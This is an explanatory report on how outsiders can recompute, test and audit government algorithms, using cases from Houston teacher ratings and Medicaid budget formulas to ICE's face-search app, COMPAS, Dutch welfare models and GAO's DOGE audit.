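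In 2011 Houston's school district began rating teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical model owned by the software company SAS. The model compared the test score growth of each teacher's students with the state average. SAS divided the result by its margin of uncertainty and put each teacher in one of five bands. In 2012 the district made low scores grounds for not renewing a teacher's contract, and aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

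The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the district admitted that it did not verify or audit the scores SAS sent, and the teachers' expert, the economist Jesse Rothstein, could not reproduce the scores even with much more access to the code than a teacher would get. Ravitch (2017), in *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM*, names two prominent researchers who testified for the district, but according to the opinion nobody rebutted Rothstein's evidence that checking a score required SAS's secret equations and code.

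Ravitch also writes that Houston terminated 221 teachers in one year based on their scores. The opinion documents fewer cases. It cites 12 union members who, according to the union's president, lost their contracts over low scores. All 12 resigned, retired or moved to other jobs without a termination hearing. The opinion also cites severance deals for dozens of other teachers.

The district had told teachers that it would not recalculate one teacher's disputed score, because it would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for everyone and the rerun could change other teachers' ratings. Judge Stephen Smith concluded that each score was only as accurate as all the others, so a teacher would need everyone's data to check her own score.

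Smith relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982), in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests and could not retest their urine samples, which no longer existed. The appeals court had held that the controllers needed a chance to test the results themselves, and that a description of the laboratory's general methods was not enough. Smith thought teachers had the same right. The district objected that nobody has a constitutional right to replicate a score "down to the last decimal point". Smith replied that a hundredth of a point could move a teacher into a different band.

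Smith used "accuracy" to mean only that SAS had followed its own method correctly, with the right data and working software. He considered separately whether the scores measured good teaching, and the district won on that point. Rothstein had agreed that the scores correlated with teachers' effect on test results, and Smith held that the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". The district could therefore lawfully choose a crude method, but it could not dismiss teachers based on results that nobody outside SAS could check.

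*The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) describes the decision as finding a due process violation, but Smith only refused to dismiss the claim before trial. The parties settled in October 2017, so there was no final judgment. The decision is persuasive authority for other judges but doesn't bind them.

Smith wrote that when an agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone, and he did not order SAS to reveal anything. In the settlement, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores the teachers could not verify. The American Federation of Teachers said this ended such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the court's standards.

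### Idaho's disability budgets

Idaho's Medicaid program sets an annual budget for each adult with a developmental disability who receives care outside an institution. An assessor records the person's needs. Software then starts from a fixed sum and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer. One woman's calculation for 2011 to 2012 began at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation.

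When Idaho cut people's budgets, it refused to disclose the formula and called the reasons for the cuts "trade secrets", according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The recipients sued in 2012, and in a partial settlement the state agreed to let them and the public inspect and copy its budget methods and tools.

The settlement left out a booklet of about 20 pages that assessors used to score people's abilities and behavior. Assessors copied points from many of its pages onto worksheets and added them up by hand, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The state let recipients look at particular questions and answers but not copy them, and it kept the booklet out of appeal hearings. As a result, even a recipient who knew the formula could be unable to prove that an assessor had added wrongly.

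The booklet's publisher warned that copying would cost it money and let people prepare their answers. In a 2016 *Memorandum Decision and Order*, Judge Lynn Winmill of the US District Court for the District of Idaho weighed that harm against the risk of wrongly cutting someone's care and held that the ban on copying violated due process. He suggested protecting the publisher with a confidentiality order and disclosing only the pages needed to check the scores.

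The lawsuit also revealed problems that recomputing an individual budget would not have found. The state started with 3,512 past records but used only 733 to build the formula. One of the rejected records gave a person's budget as $24 million. The judge wrote that 66 percent of the original sample went unused, but by his own figures it was 79 percent. The 66 percent figure is about right only if the count excludes the first 1,300 records the state discarded.

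State staff estimated that the formula gave 10 to 15 percent of people too little. Before the state abolished human reconsideration of budgets, reviewers raised 62 percent of those they reconsidered. People who thought their budget was too low were presumably more likely to ask, so that rate can't be applied to all budgets. But the state had never checked how many budgets were insufficient, and Winmill held that the formula was unreliable enough to also violate due process.

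The judge gave the state 90 days to propose how it would let recipients use the booklet in appeals, find each of them a competent representative, and define the vague "health and safety" standard for increasing a budget. The state also had to plan how to improve the formula and test it regularly. Because experts disagreed about how to fix the formula, he told the state to work with the recipients' lawyers.

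Idaho later considered replacing the booklet with another company's assessment, whose publisher did not let Medicaid recipients see the manual. The state asked the court to approve that restriction. The ACLU of Idaho (2023) reports that Magistrate Judge Candy Dale refused, writing that withholding the manual even during appeals "defies logic". The ruling extended Winmill's reasoning to a tool the state had not yet adopted, so Idaho could reject the product before anyone's budget depended on it.

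### The Arkansas care-hours algorithm

The Arkansas cases show better than the others that recomputation can find errors, although the courts decided them on other grounds. Until 2016, nurses decided how many hours of home care a disabled person received through the state's Medicaid program. The Arkansas Department of Human Services then adopted an algorithm that sorted people into 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours.

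Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide by the lawyers who sued the department, reports that 47 percent of beneficiaries, about 4,000 people, had their hours cut. The department set the hours for each group and, according to the guide, admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind them. Without that data, nobody could recompute the hours set for each group, even with the full code.

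At a federal trial in October 2016, the Legal Aid lawyer Kevin De Liban asked Brant Fries, the algorithm's author, to check by hand the case of his client, Ethel Jacobs. The state's lawyer then admitted "a mistake", according to the transcript cited by Calo and Citron. The software vendor had used a version of the algorithm that left out diabetes. Fries later estimated that the omission had reduced care for about 19 percent of beneficiaries, though he considered the choice of version a close call, not an error. The vendor accepted responsibility for a separate mistake in coding cerebral palsy, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours.

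The department had found neither problem. Its senior officials testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody there who could explain it. De Liban taught himself how it worked by comparing the code and the assessment handbook with the cases of more than 150 people. His work suggests that outsiders can recompute a complicated result if they have the rules and the inputs, but few disabled people have a lawyer with that much time.

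Recomputation would not have caught every bad result. The amputee whose care the program cut because he had no "foot problems" may well have received exactly the hours the rules required.

In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled for Jacobs on her claims about inadequate notice and issued a permanent injunction on them, but rejected her claim that the state lacked clear standards. Legal Aid then sued in state court for seven other beneficiaries, and that case reached the Arkansas Supreme Court as *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The court upheld a temporary order protecting the seven from cuts (Midpage, 2017). The justices thought the plaintiffs would probably prove that the department had not properly told the public about the new method before adopting it.

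In May 2018, the trial judge barred the Arkansas Department of Human Services from using the algorithm for anyone in the state until it adopted the method properly, according to the department's *Court Ordered Information*. But the department could meet that condition by publishing a better notice and adopting the rule again, without giving anyone the means to recompute a result.

### Working models and hidden assumptions

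European courts have considered similar disputes over policy models. In *Eisai v. NICE* (2008), the drug company Eisai challenged NICE, the body that advises England's health service on which treatments are worth their cost. NICE had relied on an economic model in a spreadsheet when it recommended restricting Eisai's Alzheimer's drug, donepezil, to patients with moderate disease. It gave companies a read-only version of the model, so Eisai couldn't change an assumption and see how the estimated cost changed.

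The Court of Appeal held that fairness required NICE to release the working version, because companies could not otherwise comment properly on a central part of the evidence. With a working version, companies can do more than recompute the result, since they can also change the assumptions and see how much the conclusion depends on them. NICE still kept the restriction in 2009 after further consultation, but extended its recommendation to mild disease in 2011 after a new review.

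The Dutch government used a program called AERIUS to estimate how much nitrogen a farm or other project would deposit on protected nature sites. Here, by contrast, anyone could run the calculator online, but environmental groups challenging farm permits could not properly check the data and assumptions behind it. In May 2017 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, warned that such a program could become a "black box" that puts citizens at a disadvantage against the government. It required ministers to publish the choices, data and assumptions in full, on time and without being asked.

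The Dutch Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to automated property valuations in 2018. These rulings help people who don't know what to ask for, because the government has to disclose the material before they ask. However, a list of assumptions may not be enough to reproduce a result without the program, and in the AERIUS case the program alone was not enough either.

In 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the release of source code in the BOSCO case, which would bring recomputation closer. The same year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on the case of a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how her data had been used, and that simply handing over a complex formula would not be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed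 information to a regulator or court, which decides what the customer may see. The ruling strengthens the right to an explanation, but a customer could receive everything it requires and still be unable to recompute her score.

### Vendor secrecy and other people's data

Secrecy remains a practical obstacle for people who rely on home care. *Automation and the Fight for Healthcare* (Osman, Paul and Weil, 2025) describes how researchers at the nonprofit Upturn asked all 50 states for records on the algorithms that decide who qualifies. They obtained documents from fewer than half of the states and the algorithms themselves for only five, two of which had already released theirs. Four states refused, citing their vendors' proprietary interests.

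Missouri was one of the exceptions. In 2018 it published a draft algorithm, and advocates worked with Upturn to audit it before it took effect. They projected that more than half of the people then receiving care would lose it. The final version removed far fewer people from care. Early publication let the advocates challenge the algorithm on everyone's behalf, whereas a successful individual appeal usually leaves the algorithm unchanged.

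Osman and colleagues warn that arguments over accuracy can distract from the political question of how much care a state will pay for. They found that the five algorithms gave significantly different results for the same person under the same federal requirement. Even if each state calculated its own result perfectly, recomputation could not show which state had set the right limit on care.

Vendors may also benefit when an agency says their score is only one factor in a decision. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a secret risk score in sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. Houston made a similar argument and lost, because its official policy was to remove most teachers with low scores. An outsider who wants to recompute a result may therefore first have to show that it affected the decision.

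Depending on the method, recomputing a result may require other people's private data. An Idaho recipient could check her budget using only her own answers, but a Houston teacher would have needed the test scores of students across Texas. A court could let an expert examine such data under a confidentiality order, or an agency might use cryptography to prove that the calculation was correct without revealing the data.

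### Models that change

The Idaho formula would give the same answer today for the same numbers, but a learned model might not. If the benefits agency retrained its fraud-scoring model in March, running a January claim through the new version would not show whether the January score was right. Checking that score requires the old model, the exact inputs, and the code that prepared them, and an agency that has overwritten these can't check its own past decisions either.

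Language model outputs can also be hard to reproduce because the models usually choose words partly at random. Turning off this randomness may not be enough. In a 2025 experiment at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, Horace He and colleagues sent the same prompt to a language model 1,000 times with the random choice turned off and got 80 different answers, because small differences in how the computers grouped requests had changed the arithmetic. After the researchers rewrote the relevant code, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the system ran more slowly.

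An agency that runs its own model could therefore make its results repeatable if it accepted the drawbacks. An agency that uses a company's chatbot has less control, because the company may change or retire the model. For example, putting DOGE's question about the humanities grants to a newer version of ChatGPT would not show whether the old version had answered consistently.

When a run can't be repeated exactly, an outsider could ask the agency to put the same file through the model many times. If the model recommends holding a payment in 98 of 100 runs, the original recommendation was probably not a matter of chance. If it recommends a hold in only 55, the claimant has good evidence that her payment depended on something close to a coin toss.

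## Independent testing of a deployed system

Running the same file through a model 100 times shows whether its answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be wrong. To learn how often a system is right, a tester has to compare its output with facts established some other way. How far an outsider can do this depends mainly on what the agency lets them see.

### Levels of access

| Access | What the tester gets | What it could show about the invented fraud score |
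|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Past scores and decisions | Whether payments stop at a score of 80, and whether the software flags some groups more often |
| Queries | The chance to submit test claims and see the scores | Whether a new bank account raises the score when nothing else changes |
| Model and data | The software and the records it works on | How the score treats all 100,000 claims, and which facts count most |
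| Observation in use | Caseworkers doing their jobs, or taking part in an experiment | Whether caseworkers make up their own minds |

The spreadsheet that the New York Civil Liberties Union won from ICE contained only the system's outputs, but they were enough to undermine the agency's statement about individual review. A tester who can query a system can run a controlled experiment but can't tell how common the test claims are in practice. Even with the model and all the data, a tester can't measure the accuracy of a fraud score unless someone has established which claims were fraudulent.

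Even a tester who has all the code can't tell whether caseworkers read the files. Froude argues that AI systems affect decisions before a person sees the output, because they have already left some information out. Her example is the border surveillance towers. Agents can't watch the whole border, so the towers' alerts determine where they go. This is a good argument for observing such systems in use, although she offers no measurements. A tester could have people watch randomly chosen footage that produced no alert and count the migrants the software missed.

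Agencies often refuse access to data because of privacy. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe a system built by the nonprofit OpenMined that lets researchers analyze data without seeing it. In a 2023 trial, the video platform Dailymotion put its recommendation data on a secure server and gave outside researchers made-up data to use while writing their code. Dailymotion reviewed the code and ran it on the real data. The researchers received only the result, which was that the platform did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. A benefits agency could do the same with claimants' records.

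However, the owner could refuse any question in these trials. Beers and Toner also warn that an owner could cheat by deleting logs or swapping in a different model during the test. A later trial with the UK's AI Safety Institute and the AI company Anthropic let the tester keep its questions secret, which stops an owner from training a model to pass. The model and questions in that trial were already public, so it was a rehearsal for testing a sensitive system.

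### From the laboratory to the field

*Inside DHS's RIVR* (Singal, 2026) describes a DHS program that tests software for checking identity documents. The testers use genuine and counterfeit IDs and smartphone images, and measure error rates independently of the companies that make the software. In the laboratory they know the right answers, whereas an officer in the field rarely finds out whether a document that passed was a forgery.

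But an error rate measured in a laboratory may not hold elsewhere. Face recognition software that does well with passport photos may do worse when an officer photographs a moving person at night. The people being photographed may also differ from those in the test. A 2019 report on demographic effects by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests many companies' face recognition software, found that false matches were often 10 to more than 100 times as common for some groups as for others. An average error rate from test photos of mostly white people could therefore badly understate the error rate in immigration enforcement.

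The task can also change while the software stays the same. At an airport gate, a system may only have to compare a traveler with the passengers booked on one flight, nearly all of whom are in its photo set. On the street, the same software may have to search a national database for someone who isn't in it.

How staff use the results can change the error rate. For example, an officer who gets no match might keep taking new photos until the app returns a name. Each search adds another chance of a false match, which a laboratory test of single searches would not measure.

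### How many cases to check

A tester doesn't need to check every decision. If a tester checks about 300 cases chosen at random and finds no errors, that supports an error rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. If the true rate were 1 percent, each case would have a 99 percent chance of being right, and the chance that all 300 were right would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If the system were wrong in at least 1 percent of cases, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 300 would be less than 5 percent. For other sample sizes, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives roughly the highest error rate that is still plausible when the sample contains no errors. It takes about 3,000 cases without an error to support a rate below one in 1,000. If the tester finds 3 errors in 300 cases, the observed rate is 1 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.6 percent.

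The same arithmetic applies to each group separately. If only 30 of the 300 people are recent immigrants and testers find no errors among those 30, the error rate for recent immigrants could still plausibly be nearly 10 percent.

The sample also has to come from the right cases. The fraud software leaves 97,200 claims unflagged, of which 200 are fraudulent. A tester who investigated 300 unflagged claims at random would have about a 54 percent chance of finding no fraud at all. That result would be consistent with as many as about 970 missed frauds, and if the software missed that many, it would be catching fewer than half of all fraudulent claims. To estimate how much fraud the software misses, the tester would need to check thousands of unflagged claims.

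To get a random sample, the tester draws cases by lot from a complete list. If the agency picks the cases, it can pick easy ones. Complaints gathered by critics are not a random sample, because people complain when they think something has gone wrong. A hundred verified complaints could come from 1,000 decisions or from a million. Complaints can also understate a problem, since someone ICE has deported may have no way to complain, and a fraudster the software missed has good reason to keep quiet. Neither a critic's count of complaints nor an agency's lack of them shows how often the system is wrong.

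A single verified complaint can still refute a claim that something never happens. Complaints can also help a tester decide where to look. If most of them come from one office, the tester can draw a larger sample there.

### Searching a billion faces

Face search software gives each pair of photos a similarity score and reports those above a cut-off. Its false-match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score above the cut-off. A rate of one in a million sounds very low, and for unlocking a phone, which involves one comparison, it is. A search compares one photo with everyone in the database, called the gallery, so the expected number of false candidates is:

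false candidates = gallery size × false-match rate

Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that the government databases behind ICE's Mobile Fortify app contain more than 1.2 billion face images. If one in a million comparisons produced a false match, searching all of them would return about 1,200 false candidates. 404 Media's *Inside ICE's Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*, based on the app's user manuals, gives a figure of 200 million images, which would return about 200 false candidates at the same rate.

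These figures are illustrative because they assume that the software searches every image and that every pair has the same false-match rate. Some images show the same person, so 1,200 candidate images would show fewer than 1,200 people. An agency can raise the cut-off, but to get one false candidate per 100 searches of 1.2 billion images, it would need a false-match rate of about one in 120 billion. A higher cut-off also makes the software miss more true matches.

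The number of false candidates matters less if the person is in the gallery. Her own photo will usually score highest, and an app that displays only the top result will then show the right name. If she isn't in the gallery, every candidate is wrong, and the app will show a stranger's name unless all of them fall below the cut-off. A test that includes only people in the gallery would miss this kind of error.

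### What DHS has said about Mobile Fortify

The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* summarizes a privacy analysis that DHS prepared in February 2025, three months before agents began using the app. An agent photographs a person's face, and a matching service run by Customs and Border Protection looks for a match. If it finds none, the agent can photograph the person's fingerprints and search a second database. People can't decline to be photographed. DHS keeps the photos for 15 years, even if they match nobody.

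DHS has described the app's results in two ways that are hard to reconcile. It wrote in its January 2026 inventory entry, reproduced in DHS AI Explorer's *Mobile Fortify*, that the matching systems return "possible matches". But 404 Media reported that ICE told lawmakers the app's result is a "definitive" determination of immigration status and that officers should trust it over a birth certificate. An officer should check a possible match against other evidence, such as a birth certificate. EPIC and its co-signers quoted the most recent DHS policy they knew of, which did not allow a face match to be the sole basis for enforcement.

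The January entry also shows that ICE had finished little of the required checking. The app had been in use for eight months, but ICE marked its pre-deployment testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, fail-safe and appeal process as "in progress". FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) noted that ICE had yet to identify the app's potential impacts. The deadline for these safeguards was more than two months away, so the unfinished work did not break OMB's rules. But ICE could not have based its claim of a "definitive" result on a completed assessment of its own.

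ICE claimed to have "sufficient" monitoring protocols in an update that EconoTimes dates to June 12 and that DHS posted in July. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop there were "pretty big questions" about what had happened since April with the high-impact systems whose safeguards DHS had only just described.

CBP may have better evidence, since it operates the matching models. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* reports that CBP uses the same shared systems at airports and border crossings, and that other inventory entries describe tools for assessing identity matching with operational data. Any accuracy figures from those tools would be worth requesting, but figures from airports would be weak evidence about street stops, for the reasons already given.

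### The reported errors and a test that would settle them

In the best-documented misidentification, the app returned two different names for a woman scanned in Oregon in 2025. A border official testified that both names were wrong, but even without that testimony, at least one had to be wrong because both were given for the same person. An auditor could look for similar contradictions in the app's logs without knowing anyone's true identity, but this would not catch an app that returned the same wrong name every time.

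WIRED reported in February 2026 that ICE had used the app 100,000 times, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. A sample of 300 cases with no errors supports an upper limit of 1 percent on the error rate. An error rate of 0.9 percent would still mean 900 wrong results in 100,000 uses.

A convincing test would have two parts. In the first, an independent laboratory would recruit volunteers, some with photos in the government databases and some without. Officers would scan them outdoors with ordinary agency phones, in different light and at different distances, without knowing who was in the databases. For volunteers without photos, any name the app returned would be an error. If the app returned no names for about 300 such volunteers, the result would support a false-match rate below 1 percent under those conditions. To support the same claim for each demographic group, the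 laboratory would need about 300 volunteers without photos from each.

In the second part, auditors would draw a random sample of real scans from the complete log. Reviewers who had not seen the app's answers would identify each scanned person from full fingerprints, documents or court files. This part would be incomplete, because officers let some people go without confirming who they were, and DHS may no longer be able to find them. The volunteers would partly make up for this.

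The auditors would also have to check the immigration records. The app can identify someone correctly and still display an old record that omits her recent citizenship. ICE's claim was about immigration status, so a low false-match rate alone would not support it.

An accuracy test would also leave open how officers should use a match. Even if the app were right 99.5 percent of the time, ICE and its critics could still disagree about whether an officer may reject a birth certificate because of a match. The answer affects more people as the app spreads. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project reports that CBP released a similar app for local police in November 2025, which responds to a face scan with an instruction either to contact ICE or to let the person go. An officer who gets only that instruction has even less to check than one who sees a name.

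### When both sides calculate correctly

In some disputes about accuracy, both sides have the data and calculate correctly. The best-known is over COMPAS, a program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. Its scores were at issue in *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin sentencing case.

In *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. They had obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request, and checked who faced new charges within two years. They had only outputs, since Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, kept the calculation secret. Counting scores of 5 and above as higher risk, their data show the following:

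| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Charged with a new crime | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Charged again, among those rated higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |
| Rated higher risk, among those not charged again | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |

ProPublica emphasized the last row, which shows that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been rated higher risk. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk rating was about equally predictive for both groups, as the second row shows.

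The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) how the two results are connected:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the software flags.
- p, the base rate, is the share of the whole group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
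- TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of people who reoffend whom the software flags.

Suppose PPV is 0.6 and TPR is 0.7 for two groups of 1,000 people, so the software seems to treat them alike. In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the software flags 350 of them. Because those 350 are 60 percent of everyone flagged, the software also flags about 233 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, a false-positive rate of about 47 percent. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The software flags 210 of them and 140 of the 700 who don't, a false-positive rate of 20 percent.

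If the two groups reoffend at different rates, a system that catches some reoffenders and wrongly flags some other people can't have the same positive predictive value, true-positive rate and false-positive rate for both groups. An agency could lower the first group's false-positive rate by raising that group's cut-off, but it would then miss more of that group's reoffenders, and a flag would probably imply a different chance of reoffending in each group. Choosing which measure to equalize is a value judgment that can't be settled by more testing.

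Some of the COMPAS dispute was still factual. The software flagged 72 percent of the Black defendants who were charged again but only 52 percent of the white ones. If it had flagged 72 percent of both, the false-positive rate for white defendants would have been about 32 percent under the formula, instead of 23, so the difference in base rates doesn't explain the whole gap in false-positive rates. The base rates are also uncertain, because the data recorded new charges, not new crimes. The data overstate the difference in reoffending if the police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, and better evidence could help show whether they are.

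An agency that says it has tested a system for bias should state which measure it used. When DHS's AI chief reported in 2024 that ICE's Hurricane Score showed no demographic bias, he gave no figures, so readers can't tell whether he meant that a high score was equally reliable for each group or that people who would not abscond were equally likely to get a high score whatever their group.

### Rotterdam's welfare model

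Few outsiders have had as much access to a government's model as the nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports had in Rotterdam. From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city used a machine-learning model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules, and investigated people near the top. Lighthouse and WIRED published their analysis of the model in 2023 as *Inside the Suspicion Machine*.

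Lighthouse had sent records requests to public bodies across Europe, and most refused to share their models. Rotterdam released its code, a list of the model's 315 variables, its own evaluations and a manual for its data scientists. It handed over the trained model when it faced possible court action under the freedom-of-information law. The reporters also obtained the training data, which covered more than 12,000 people the city had investigated.

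The reporters could therefore run the model themselves. They scored the people in the training data to see which groups ranked highest, then changed one characteristic at a time to see how the score moved. Being young, female or a parent tended to raise the score, as did having poor Dutch language skills. Some variables came from caseworkers' impressions, including comments about a person's appearance. The software recorded only that a comment existed, so praise and criticism could have the same effect on the score. An AI researcher who reviewed the results for the reporters compared the model's accuracy to random guessing.

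The city had already stopped using the model in 2021, after Rotterdam's audit office warned that it could produce biased results. Officials told the reporters that they recognized some of the findings, and they defended releasing the model as a way for others to learn from it.

The findings about the model's behavior are strong because anyone with the same files could repeat the tests. They are weaker evidence of how much harm it did. Changing one variable can create an unlikely person, such as someone with no children whose file still includes child care costs. The training data covered only people the city had chosen to investigate, so the reporters couldn't use it to measure rule-breaking among everyone else. They also couldn't observe how investigators used high scores, because the city had already retired the model.

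### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair one

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun examined it in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave them extensive documentation and let them test the model's results without seeing applicants' personal data, much as Dailymotion did with its researchers.

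Smart Check used 15 characteristics and left out gender, nationality and age. Its first version still wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens, probably because other characteristics were related to nationality. City staff gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, and the gap nearly disappeared in their tests.

In 2023 the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications over three months. The model was biased again, but this time it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It also flagged more applicants than caseworkers did without being better at finding those who deserved investigation. The city abandoned the model that November.

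The model had passed its fairness tests on past cases but failed them with new applicants, so a pre-launch test report would have misled the public. The size of the reversed bias is uncertain, because only a fraction of the 1,600 applicants were wrongly flagged and splitting them by nationality or gender leaves small groups. The comparison with caseworkers was probably the more useful result. A somewhat biased model might still improve on people who are more biased, but Amsterdam had found no gain in accuracy to offset the model's bias.

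## Who may examine a system, and what happens when an agency refuses

Amsterdam voluntarily let reporters test Smart Check, but Rotterdam handed over its trained model only when it faced possible court action. US agencies rarely give journalists or researchers that much access. Official examiners have a legal right to see agency records, though agencies don't always respect that right.

### Four questions about independence

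An examiner's independence depends on who appoints the examiner, who pays, who controls access to the evidence, and who may publish the results.

| Examiner | Who appoints | Who pays | Who controls access | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's own reviewer | The agency | The agency | The agency | The agency |
| Inspector general | In large departments, the president with Senate approval | Congress, through the agency's budget | The law grants access to agency records | The inspector general |
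| GAO | The president with Senate approval, usually from a congressional commission's list | Congress | The law grants access, with exceptions | GAO |
| Expert appointed by a court | The judge | Usually the parties | The judge | The judge |
| Outside researcher | Nobody | A university, foundation or newsroom | The agency, unless a law or court requires release | The researcher, unless the terms of access forbid it |

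If the agency hired the outside firm that tested the invented fraud score, chose its test data and owns its report, the agency controls the answers to all four questions, even though the firm may look independent. The firm may still have done honest work, but the agency could withhold a bad result and hire a friendlier firm next time.

Experts in lawsuits work for one side more often than for the judge. The plaintiffs chose Jesse Rothstein in the Houston teachers' case and David Hausman in the case against ICE. The defendants could challenge this work in court, which partly makes up for the experts' lack of neutrality.

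The power to dismiss inspectors general matters more than the power to appoint them. In January 2025 President Trump removed about 17 of them, including those at the Small Business Administration and the Departments of Veterans Affairs and Agriculture. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law by not giving Congress notice and reasons, but she did not reinstate the inspectors general. All three offices have since published criticism of their agencies' use of AI, so they have kept some independence, but outsiders cannot tell which audits they decided not to start.

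### GAO's review of DOGE

GAO's head serves a 15-year term and can't be dismissed by the president alone. Even so, agencies recently withheld much of what GAO asked for in an 18-month audit.

GAO's *DOGE* (2026) covers March 2025 to September 2026 and six agencies that had taken steps to set up teams from DOGE, the cost-cutting body that ran the humanities grant terminations. GAO wanted to know which systems the teams could use, whether the agencies had enforced their security rules, and whether the teams had followed those rules. The audit was about access to data rather than AI, but an auditor of an AI system would need similar evidence, such as lists of systems and records of who used them.

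| Agency | Information on systems | Information on safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Partial | Partial |
| Department of Education | Partial | Partial |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Partial | Partial |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | Partial | None |
| SBA | None | None |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | None | None |

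The first four agencies reported that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems, including systems for contracts, grants and staff records. GAO could not determine whether team members could view personal information or change data in those systems.

The evidence on safeguards was also incomplete. CFPB showed that six team members had received a privacy briefing and four had completed security training, but provided no proof for the others. Education supplied signed rules of behavior for five of its six team members and did not answer repeated requests for the sixth member's. The SEC showed that it had investigated one member's background in 2017, but would not confirm that the person had passed.

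In *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices*, Bracken (2026) reports that CFPB, Education and the SEC cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information as reasons for resisting GAO's requests for records. CFPB also complained of an "undue burden" on its operations. GAO replied that none of this changed its right to the records, and that agencies had routinely given it similar information for earlier security audits.

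NOAA's top lawyer argued that GAO had no authority to conduct an audit at the request of a committee's ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. The argument is weak because the law also lets GAO evaluate government programs on its own initiative. In *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*, DiMolfetta (2026) counts two agencies that challenged GAO's authority, but Bracken names only NOAA.

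### A claim refuted and a claim nobody could check

If Veterans Affairs announced that its DOGE team had followed every security rule, GAO's audit would neither support nor refute that claim. The department could not fairly cite the audit as having found no violations.

GAO's two earlier DOGE reviews had clearer results because the agencies gave it more to examine. At the National Labor Relations Board, GAO compared access request forms with sign-in logs and interviewed staff. It found no evidence that DOGE staff had used the board's systems between April 16 and July 25, 2025. The finding doesn't cover earlier dates, which GAO left to the board's inspector general.

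GAO's *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (2026) covers DOGE's access to three payment systems at the Treasury bureau that makes most federal payments. GAO found that the bureau had not fully implemented its security and privacy controls and that, as a result, a DOGE team member had failed to secure some information properly. Those findings would refute a claim that all the safeguards were in place.

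An outsider can conclude little when an agency does not answer. In the case of Education's missing form, the sixth team member may have signed it or may never have seen it. If the department had said that no such form existed, GAO could have refuted a claim that everyone had signed.

A refusal can be evidence that an agency has something to hide, but only if the agency normally cooperates. NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* reports that GAO's leaders named SBA, Education and the Commerce Department, which includes NOAA, among the least cooperative agencies. When an agency ignores GAO on many subjects, outsiders can learn little about a particular set of records from one more refusal. They can still fairly treat the agency's claim as unverified, since the agency could have supplied the evidence and chose not to.

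GAO can sometimes find another source. The Executive Office of the President did not respond to GAO's requests for interviews about DOGE staff, but GAO still established that more than 200 of those staff had held positions there.

GAO can also sue. It must first send the agency's head a written demand, wait 20 days, report the refusal to Congress and the president, and wait another 20 days. The president or OMB's director can block a lawsuit over some internal or law enforcement records by certifying that their release would substantially impair the government's operations. In 2002 a judge dismissed GAO's lawsuit for records of Vice President Cheney's energy task force because GAO's head had suffered no injury that would entitle him to sue. Congress reaffirmed in 2017 that GAO can sue, but another judge may still dismiss a lawsuit because the injury requirement comes from the Constitution.

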